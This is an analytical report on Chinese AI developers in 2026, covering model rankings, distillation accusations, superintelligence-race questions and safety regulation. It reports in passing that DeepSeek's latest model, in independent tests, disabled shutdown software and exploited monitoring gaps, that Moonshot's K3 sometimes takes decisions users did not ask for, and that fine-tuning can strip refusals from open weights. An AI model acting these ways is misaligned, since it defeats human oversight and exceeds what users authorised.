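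K3 beat Fable 5 by 42% to 35% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. But Moonshot said in its footnotes that Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Presumably, Fable 5's safeguards passed those tasks to a weaker model. K3 beat Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot wrote that K3 was behind both models overall and had "a noticeable gap in user experience". It also warned that K3 sometimes makes decisions that the user hasn't asked for.

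K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training. Moonshot trained it on hundreds of kinds of work using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the new model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Opus 5.5's 66.4% and well above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. On Moonshot's in-house test of long coding jobs, it scores 61.2%, up from K3's 55.95%. Moonshot made these gains in three months without training a new model from scratch, which suits a company short of chips.

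### Which Chinese developer leads

Moonshot leads the Chinese companies and Zhipu is second. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) lists June scores from Artificial Analysis's index of 51 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 44 each for MiniMax's M3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Moonshot's K3 scored 57 on the same version of the index a month later. The order below Moonshot and Zhipu is much less certain, because no single recent index covers all seven companies.

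| Place | Developer | Leading model | Index score, mid-2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 57 (for K3) | High |
| 2 | Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 51 (for GLM-5.2) | Fairly high |
| 3 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | – | Low |
| 4 | ByteDance | Doubao | – | Very low |
| 5–6 | DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 44 | Moderate |
| 5–6 | MiniMax | M3 | 44 | Moderate |
| 7 | Tencent | Hy3 | – | Low |

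Zhipu was ahead of Moonshot for about a month in the summer, and it still had the best open-weight score for cybersecurity in October. Its models also do well outside benchmarks. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from American researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, mentions AI researchers who kept using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another open-weight model, compares several rivals and finds MiniMax's M3 the least likely of the open models to make up an answer when it doesn't know one. M3 also uses the fewest parameters per token, which makes it cheap to run. GLM-5.2 is far ahead of the other open models in that comparison on CritPt, a test of research problems in physics. DeepSeek's ranking could change quickly now that it has about $23 billion to spend.

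Alibaba is third mainly because of the size of its latest model. Its Qwen3.8 preview has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026), nearly as many as K3, so it probably beats V4 Pro and M3, though not K3. ByteDance's place is a guess based on its spending and its large research staff. Tencent's Hy3 was popular with developers in July, but the company rebuilt its model team only this year and was well behind before that.

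On this evidence, startups lead the internet companies in model quality. In his October lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) picked four key open-weight releases of 2026, three from Zhipu and one from Moonshot. His list for 2025 had included Alibaba's Qwen3. The internet companies have far more users and money, but serving hundreds of millions of people takes up chips that could train models, and a startup can put nearly all its staff on one model. The lead is narrow, and a ByteDance model that outsiders haven't tested properly might already have ended it.

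### Anthropic's accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is over using a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's answers to train a rival model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (prompts and their replies) for this purpose. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as coding and using software tools. The three companies didn't immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

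In a report on 10 September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of over 23 million exchanges, nearly seven times the February figure. Michael Kratsios of the White House had made a similar accusation in July. In its own account of K3, Moonshot credits the model's design, data and reinforcement learning.

The Chinese regulator's investigation that followed concerns data leaks, not copying, but if Moonshot and DeepSeek admitted that user data had reached Claude, they would support part of Anthropic's case.

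The counts of exchanges come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Even if the counts are accurate, they don't show how much of the material went into training or how much it improved the models.

### How much distillation could explain

Most of K3's general knowledge must have come from sources other than Claude, whose answers could have made up only a small part of its training data. If the 23 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens each (a guess), they would contain about 115 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025 and probably used more for K3, so the exchanges would be less than 1% of the total.

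A small amount of good data can still matter a lot late in training. DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it trained small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1. The models became much better at mathematics, and one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Moonshot's alleged total is almost 30 times as large. Transcripts of Claude doing coding jobs would be especially useful, because they show how a strong model plans a task and recovers from mistakes, which ordinary web pages rarely do.

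The release dates limit what Moonshot could have taken from the newest American models. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, 37 days before K3. That is long enough to add examples to the last stage of training but far too short to train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Any larger contribution must have come from older Claude models, which K3 outscored on most tests.

The number of exchanges also doesn't match how the models rank. MiniMax had nearly four times as many as Moonshot in February, yet its M3 was well behind GLM-5.2 in June. Zhipu, which made GLM-5.2, was not among the companies that Anthropic accused in February. This is weak evidence, since Zhipu may have distilled models without anyone noticing, but it suggests that other things matter more than distillation. Lambert takes that view of K3 in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, which calls the model an example of a Chinese company doing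 well at "scaling the known areas", among them data, algorithms and architecture.

K3's poor results on the Chrome test may, by contrast, be evidence of distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a possible explanation. American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their models' answers would have seen few good examples. But K3 could also have done badly because Moonshot spent little effort on hacking. K3.1 Pro did better on the simulated networks a few months later, which shows that Moonshot could improve this ability quickly but doesn't show where the training data came from.

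Distillation probably saved Moonshot and MiniMax some months of work on coding and agents, and it may account for much of the difference between a three-month lag and a longer one. It can't explain K3's design, its efficient training or most of its knowledge. We will have better evidence if American developers manage to stop distillation. If the lag on new, unpublished tests then grew to eight months or more, distillation would have mattered more than the token counts suggest.

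## Whether China is racing to build superintelligence

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI, and a few talk about superintelligence. The Chinese state's plans are mostly about getting AI used throughout the economy and making it run on Chinese chips. Beijing could try to put the country's best researchers and computers into a single project, but nothing in this year's funding, hiring or chip deals suggests it has started.

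### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng repeatedly told investors at an online meeting in May 2026 that he was committed to AGI, according to a source cited by Jiang. He said DeepSeek was interested only in what would make its models more intelligent. Liang had a reason to sound ambitious, since he was raising 50 billion yuan, but he had named the same goal in a 2024 interview, when DeepSeek wasn't looking for investors. DeepSeek has also acted as if he meant it, since it barely advertises and earns very little from an app with 130 million monthly users.

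Yang Zhilin wants Moonshot to build an AI system that improves itself. At AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he explained why he would keep working on AGI by quoting an answer from Moonshot's chatbot. According to ChinaTalk, the answer was that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

Researchers call Yang's goal recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. According to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), the British mathematician Jack Good described this runaway cycle in the 1960s, and many people in the industry now think that nobody could catch the first company to start one. Chow also reports that Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted at a state-backed forum in March that "self-evolution" would dominate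 AI development for the following 12 months. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it creates new risks for human oversight. An early version of Moonshot's K3 has already done most of the work of speeding up the company's low-level code, a small step towards self-improvement.

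Other companies have more ordinary goals. Baichuan and 01.AI have given up on the largest models. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at AGI-Next that a consumer who asks what to eat today doesn't need a bigger model, and that the answer improves more if the chatbot can take into account the cold weather and what the user's spouse likes.

Chinese researchers also disagree about the route to AGI. Most participants in the American debate assume that ever larger language models will lead there. American Affairs reports that only some Chinese thinkers share this view, and that it is strongest at the startups that build models.

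### Alibaba's three stages

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the most detailed Chinese account of superintelligence in a speech on 24 September 2025. A ChinaTalk (2025) column called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has the full text, in which Wu divides the path into three stages:

1. AI learns from people. A model trained on the world's written knowledge learns to converse and reason.
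2. AI acts for people. It breaks a task into steps, uses software tools and writes its own code. Wu said the industry had reached this stage.
3. AI improves itself and surpasses people. It learns directly from raw data about the physical world instead of human summaries. It also builds its own training systems and redesigns its own models.

Wu gave the example of a car company planning next year's model. Today an AI would work from customer surveys, which are second-hand. He argued that an AI with all the data the cars produce could design a better car than any human team.

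The speech was also a sales pitch. Wu predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms would survive worldwide and that their output would replace energy as the most important commodity. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it would profit if customers believed him, whether or not superintelligence arrived.

Alibaba's spending plans are less dramatic than Wu's language. He repeated the company's promise to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years and said it would spend more. Amazon planned to spend nearly four times that amount in 2026 alone. Wu also expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26% more each year. Although that is fast growth in energy use, it is slow for a company that expects to win a race to superintelligence in the next few years.

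### The odds that a Chinese company will lead

At AGI-Next, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao said it was "highly likely", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance at 20% and called that optimistic.

Yao mainly argued that Chinese companies quickly copy and improve whatever others have shown to work, as they did with electric cars. But he said China would need better lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, more businesses willing to pay for AI, and more people willing to bet on unproven ideas. When asked who would lead if a new way of building AI emerged by 2027, he named OpenAI. He was therefore optimistic about China catching up by known methods, which might not be enough if superintelligence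 requires a new one.

Lin based his estimate on computing power. He thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China, though Epoch AI's figures suggest a ratio closer to seven. He hoped that scarcity would push Chinese engineers to design models and chips together, and he described how Alibaba had missed a chance to do so. In 2021 the company's chip designers asked him what models would look like in three years, because a new chip takes that long to develop. Lin wouldn't commit to an answer. The basic design of the models didn't change, and he regretted not having pushed the chip designers harder.

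Tang was gloomier about the present. He said the gap with the United States might be widening, because the best American models are closed and China's success with open ones makes people feel better than they should. Eleven months later, estimates put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public American ones, which gives little support to his fear. But these estimates don't measure how far ahead American companies' unreleased models are.

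The moderator's question wasn't quite about superintelligence, and nobody defined "leading". A Chinese company could have the most users or the highest sales without having the most capable model.

### The state's plans for AI

China's cabinet issued its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and sets targets for uptake of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. None of the targets is for reaching AGI. But the plan also supports AI chips, very large computing clusters and a national computing network, all of which would help a developer trying to build superintelligence.

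The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. These are technologies that foreign governments can cut off. A separate passage on AI focuses instead on adoption, with calls to carry out AI Plus and take the lead in industrial applications.

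Translation can make official Chinese statements sound like stronger evidence of a race than they are. The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. In April 2023 the Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's top leaders, said China should pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and the leaders may have meant programs like it.

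On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict overseas deployment of the listed models but let companies keep selling access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

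Under the draft, Moonshot could still serve foreign customers from its own machines, and anyone could keep downloading the weights it has already published. But if a company needed a licence, even a simplified one, to release a new model's weights, officials could refuse a release they thought too valuable. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two would probably want to use that power now, because published models and methods also help American developers. The draft, however, treats open publication as something to encourage.

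### Adoption, self-reliance or a race

American officials and advisers have often described China as racing towards AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report gave little direct evidence that AGI was the Chinese government's goal.

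The state's behaviour since then further supports the argument. Officials have limited foreign travel by leading researchers and reversed the sale of Manus to Meta. State investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round. Official warnings about losing control of AI suggest that at least some officials take very powerful AI seriously. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have also argued that China is pursuing AGI by routes other than language models, including robots and AI modelled on the brain. If they are right, looking for one giant language-model project would miss part of the effort.

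Other analysts see China's AI push as economic policy. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) says that China increasingly treats AI as infrastructure for the whole economy and ties it to productivity growth as the economy slows. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are. The treatment of the internet companies fits this pattern. Regulators punished them in 2021, then welcomed them back in 2023, when growth was weak and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind.

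China's treatment of Nvidia's chips is the best evidence that it isn't putting a race to superintelligence above all its other goals. For much of 2026 the government held up imports of H200s so that companies would buy Chinese chips, even though Moonshot and Zhipu sometimes had to turn customers away because they lacked computing power. Officials who believed that the next 18 months would decide the race would have let in every chip they could get.

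The same policy makes sense if the contest lasts ten years or more. If American supplies can stop at any time, as Nvidia's did in November, a country with its own chip industry will be better placed in 2035 than one that relied on imports. The state therefore appears to be racing for self-reliance and widespread use of AI, while several of the companies it regulates are racing to build AGI.

### The scenario in which Beijing pools its laboratories

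*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how this could change. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 that he can no longer ignore AGI and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies first have to share information. Over the following year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, a fictional company, and pool their data, methods and machines. The state builds a huge, secure data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI chips.

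In the scenario, the pooled project still lags because its models are weaker than the leading American company's and so speed up its research less. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal that company's newest model.

The project meant this as a detailed guess. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they wrote it, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many Chinese-language articles left out China and the race and covered only the technical story.

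| | *AI 2027*, mid-2026 | China in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing power | About 12% | About 10% |
| Lag behind the American leader | About 6 months | 3 to 8 months in recent estimates |
| Sharing between companies | The state requires it | Companies publish many methods voluntarily |
| Where the chips go | Nearly half work for one group | Spread among competing companies |
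| Researchers | Start to join one group, later a secure site | Stay with their employers but need approval to travel abroad |

The scenario's forecasts for chips and the lag were good, but it predicted that competition between Chinese companies would end, and competition has grown instead. In 2026, five startups raised almost $40 billion, Xiaomi became a serious developer, and Moonshot began preparing to sell shares to the public. When China finally let in some H200s in August, they went to ByteDance and Tencent, which compete with each other.

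### What pooling would achieve

A project that pooled half of China's computing power would still have less than a leading American company. It would have about 5% of the world's computing power. The United States has about 72%, so an American developer with a fifth of that (a guess) would have about 14%, nearly three times as much as the Chinese project. Pooling every AI chip in China would mostly close the gap, but it would leave none to run Doubao, Qwen or anything else Beijing wants people to use under its AI Plus plan.

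A national project would also struggle to train one model on all the machines, because chips from Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba need different software and sit in data centres hundreds of miles apart. But it could fairly easily divide thousands of separate experiments among the machines.

Pooling would end some duplicated work. Several Chinese companies now pay for similar training runs, and each repeats mistakes the others have already made. But the state would have to choose who leads, and it could easily choose badly. In early 2023 Baidu would have been an obvious choice, and few officials would have picked DeepSeek, which barely existed, or Moonshot, which was just starting.

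Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who advises the government, was asked in 2024 whether China could pool its computing resources for a major AI breakthrough. He said it might have been possible under the planned economy, but "today it would be very difficult". *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) points out that the government was already building a national computing network, meant to work like a power grid. Such a network helps users rent spare machines in other regions, whereas pooling machines for one project could mean taking them away from paying customers. China concentrated its scientists to build an atomic bomb in the 1960s, but it didn't have to merge private companies that had foreign shareholders and customers abroad.

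Foreign customers now matter more to Chinese developers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes foreign demand as the driver of their growth, because text models earn little in China. A secret national project would put much of that foreign revenue at risk, and the state would have to replace what was lost.

These obstacles could delay a determined government but wouldn't stop it. Officials already control licences, chip imports and stock market listings, and they can keep a founder from leaving the country. The main reason they haven't acted is probably that they don't yet think they need to.

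### Signs of a national project

A shift to a single project would be hard to hide completely, because China's best chips and researchers are scarce and many people track them. The clearest early sign would be a change in who gets chips. If ByteDance and Tencent suddenly had to hand over imported machines, or one developer got most of Huawei's output, customers would notice within weeks. A rush to import as many Nvidia chips as possible would also suggest that Beijing now valued speed over self-reliance.

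Model releases are also easy to watch. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish models. If all three stopped at about the same time without a commercial explanation, that would be a strong sign of a race. In a race, officials might also block the planned listings of Moonshot and DeepSeek, since a listed company has to tell investors what it is doing. StepFun's paused listing is weak evidence of this, because the reported cause is a political investigation in Shanghai.

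Recruiters would probably notice if dozens of senior researchers from rival companies moved to the same place. The only sign so far is the travel restrictions, which could equally be meant to keep foreign companies from hiring researchers away.

### Why some forecasters expect an explosion in 2027

The argument for a race became stronger in November 2026, when the research group METR estimated that AI research at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

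*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The result was a surprise because Lifland and Kokotajlo had calculated in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to 75%.

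Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company has one when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027. The table shows the date each of their methods gives for the superhuman researcher.

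| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

All four start from similar evidence about one American company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

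### What the critics dispute

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that research has sped up but doubts that AI's work explains most of the speedup. Anthropic probably also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

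He also distrusts what researchers say about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues. By his calculation, this corresponds to people working about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress being only 10–12% faster.

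Even complete automation of AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. An AI that excels at designing other AIs might still lack the data to become a great chemist or military general. METR measured AI research, so its findings don't show whether such an AI would also excel in other fields.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the cycle of self-improvement would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose an improvement makes AI 10% better, and the better AI's research then adds another 1–2%. Each later round adds even less, so the total gain levels off at 11–12.5%. A runaway would require each round to add at least as much as the last. Naam wrote this in September, before METR's report, and evidence since then suggests that he underestimated the cycle's strength.

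Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two sides. He now expects AI research to become fully automated sooner, but he still calls an explosion "far from inevitable". Researchers can have ideas faster than they can test them, and each test uses chips. This limit didn't prevent the recent speed-up, but it could take effect later. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so nobody could discover them without building bigger ones.

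### What a three-month lag would be worth

Suppose a Chinese developer follows the same path as the leading American company, but three months later. If AI makes research faster, the lag is still three calendar months, but each month contains more progress. The table converts this lag into months of research at normal speed.

| Speed of the American company's research | Value of a three-month lead |
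|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months of progress |
| 1.7 times normal | 5 months |
| 5 times normal | 15 months |
| 10 times normal | 30 months |

At ten times the normal speed, a three-month lead would be equivalent to about the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. The gap could grow larger than the table shows, because the table assumes that the Chinese developer speeds up just as much once it reaches the same point. To do that, it would need enough chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments. If the Chinese developer stayed at normal speed while the American company ran at 1.7 times normal, the gap would grow by more than eight months of progress in a year.

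The lead would matter less if progress soon reached a ceiling. In an example from *AI 2027*, human researchers would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, so AI working a hundred times as fast would run into them in 18 to 37 days. The American company would then slow down, and the Chinese one could reach the same level about three months later. The three-month lead would be decisive only if the United States used it to do something China couldn't undo, such as disabling Chinese data centres or building weapons China couldn't match.

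China's prospects also depend on how much computing power the cycle needs. If better software alone can drive it, China's shortage of chips matters less, but a small lead in software can grow very quickly. If every step needs more experiments, the leader pulls ahead more slowly, but China stays behind for as long as it has fewer chips. Neither case favours China in 2027. It would do better if hardware set the pace for many years and its own chip industry caught up in the meantime. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If he is right, China has at most until the end of its current five-year plan for its chip industry to catch up.

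Google's comeback is evidence that companies can catch up. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind had fallen well behind OpenAI and Anthropic by the middle of 2026, presumably with weaker internal models, and then released Gemini 4, which roughly matched their public models. This should have been very difficult if self-improvement already locked in the leader's advantage. But Google designs its own AI chips and has an enormous supply of them, so its recovery is better evidence about the value of a software lead than about Moonshot's chances.

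China could also catch up by theft. Lifland and colleagues think it could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the model's weights would remove the lag in a day. But American companies could still run about seven times as many copies, and those copies would be working on the next model. China would have to steal that one too or fall behind again.

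## How Chinese developers and regulators handle catastrophic risk

Chinese developers publish very little about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or an AI system escaping its operators' control. In mid-2026, no binding national rule required developers to test for these risks. China's leaders now warn about some of these dangers, and the government has promised safety standards and faster work on an AI law.

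### What the developers have published

In a safety framework, a developer lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them and commits to safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published one by 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

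In May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

Chinese companies have also signed voluntary commitments at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, promised to set up safety teams and test their models for misuse. A second round in July 2025 put slightly more weight on the most severe risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it. Another 13 companies signed commitments on AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

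Chinese law doesn't prevent anyone from publishing a risk framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released one with Concordia AI in July 2025, together with the results of its own tests for severe risks.

Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine of these companies had released by 15 September 2026. It found a safety result for only 31 models (3.6%), and only nine of those had one available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of the 857 must be small or minor versions, so the share may be higher for leading models. The companies may also have run tests privately.

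Some developers have recently done more. Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, and ByteDance set up a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### What the grades measure

The table compares two startups and one internet company with Anthropic, which got the highest overall grade.

| Area | What the panel considered | Zhipu (startup) | DeepSeek (startup) | Alibaba Cloud (internet company) | Anthropic |
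|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside review | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C- | D- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | Risk limits and plans for enforcing them | D- | F | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | F | F | D- | B |
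| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and policy | D | D- | D | B+ |
| Overall (score) | Average of the six areas | D- (0.88) | F (0.47) | D- (0.87) | C+ (2.66) |

Zhipu and Alibaba scored almost the same, so the grades don't show that an internet company's size and money make it more careful. But Alibaba is the only Chinese internet company in the index. The panel didn't grade ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu, or the startups MiniMax, StepFun and Moonshot, although Moonshot now has the best Chinese model. Some companies outside China also got low grades, including America's xAI with 0.65 and France's Mistral with 0.33.

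The F grades for risk assessment mostly reflect missing disclosure. The index records that Zhipu ran its final safety tests on the same version of GLM-5 that it released, but contains no details of those tests. Zhipu did publish GLM-5's score on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but presented it as a measure of ability rather than risk. The index found no mention of dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Neither company answered the institute's survey, so private tests can't be ruled out.

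DeepSeek's D- for current harms is better evidence of poor practice, because it depends partly on how the company's models behave in outside tests. A Chinese safety group has since found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). But in the group's tests, the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

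The missing frameworks are an intermediate case, because a company could have unpublished internal limits, but outsiders can't hold it to them. The grades for governance are the hardest to interpret. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at Zhipu and DeepSeek, while Alibaba got a slightly better grade despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

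The index also reflects its publisher's views. The institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they chose, so two reviewers could grade the same evidence differently.

Asia Society reports that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of regulatory compliance, not as a research priority of their own. Several people it spoke to in China blamed American chip controls for leaving developers with less computing power for safety tests. The shortage could limit tests of long tasks, which use a lot of computing power, but it doesn't explain the missing safety frameworks, since writing one doesn't require any.

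### What open weights change

A company that runs its model only on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the trained refusals, and can often remove those with some further training on examples of compliance. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

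Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic could cut off access because users had never received the weights. If Moonshot had received a similar order after publishing K3's weights, it could have closed its own service but couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. A later, safer version wouldn't necessarily replace those copies either, because nobody has to install it.

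K3's size offers some protection, since few criminals could assemble the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends for running it. But a government or well-funded group could, and others could rent access from a careless hosting company. Smaller open models need much less equipment.

Weakening a dangerous ability, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because users then have to teach the model a skill, not just remove its refusals. But K3.1 Pro still performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the British government's simulated networks, so it kept much of its hacking ability. Releasing a model in stages can reveal problems early, but only if the company publishes the weights last.

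Developers reply that openness also helps defenders. Security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A hospital or a small country's government can do the same without sending its data abroad or paying an American company. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, discusses whether open models should count as global public goods.

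Outside scrutiny is a strong argument for open weights in China's case because the companies publish few results of their own. Independent researchers can test an open model as often as they like without asking its developer. But weights alone don't reveal what data a model was trained on, and most outsiders get them only at release, when it is too late to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, much further behind the best American models in safety than in ability.

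*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a company publishes a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that it can control the risks. This would leave most models open. Deciding who judges the evidence is difficult, because a company competing to attract developers has a strong reason to find its own model safe.

### What shareholders have asked for

It is unclear whether Alibaba, Tencent or any other internet company has asked a startup it partly owns to take safety measures. The reported terms of DeepSeek's two funding rounds cover votes, share sales and financial information, but not safety. Investors could have raised it privately.

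Tencent has no voting rights at DeepSeek, so it can't insist on safety tests there. Alibaba probably has more influence over Moonshot, especially if it supplies the chips, but it would be asking Moonshot for a safety framework when it hasn't published one itself. Both investors have a financial reason to care, because a startup could lose its foreign customers or its permission to operate in China if its model were used in a serious attack. Moonshot's prospectus will have to describe the main risks to its business, and may show whether its investors have considered this risk.

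### What Chinese rules require now

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States in some respects, but its binding rules mostly concern content, personal data and fraud. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the public has usually had to carry out a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator, which can refuse registration.

A technical standard sets out how to do the assessment. Under the 2024 version, a company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those used in the test. It must also answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by making the model refuse everything. The standard lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. It is formally voluntary, but regulators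 use it to judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a hidden mark in the file and, in many cases, a visible notice. Officials can fine companies that break AI and data rules up to 50 million yuan or 5% of their turnover, and can suspend a service or remove it from app stores.

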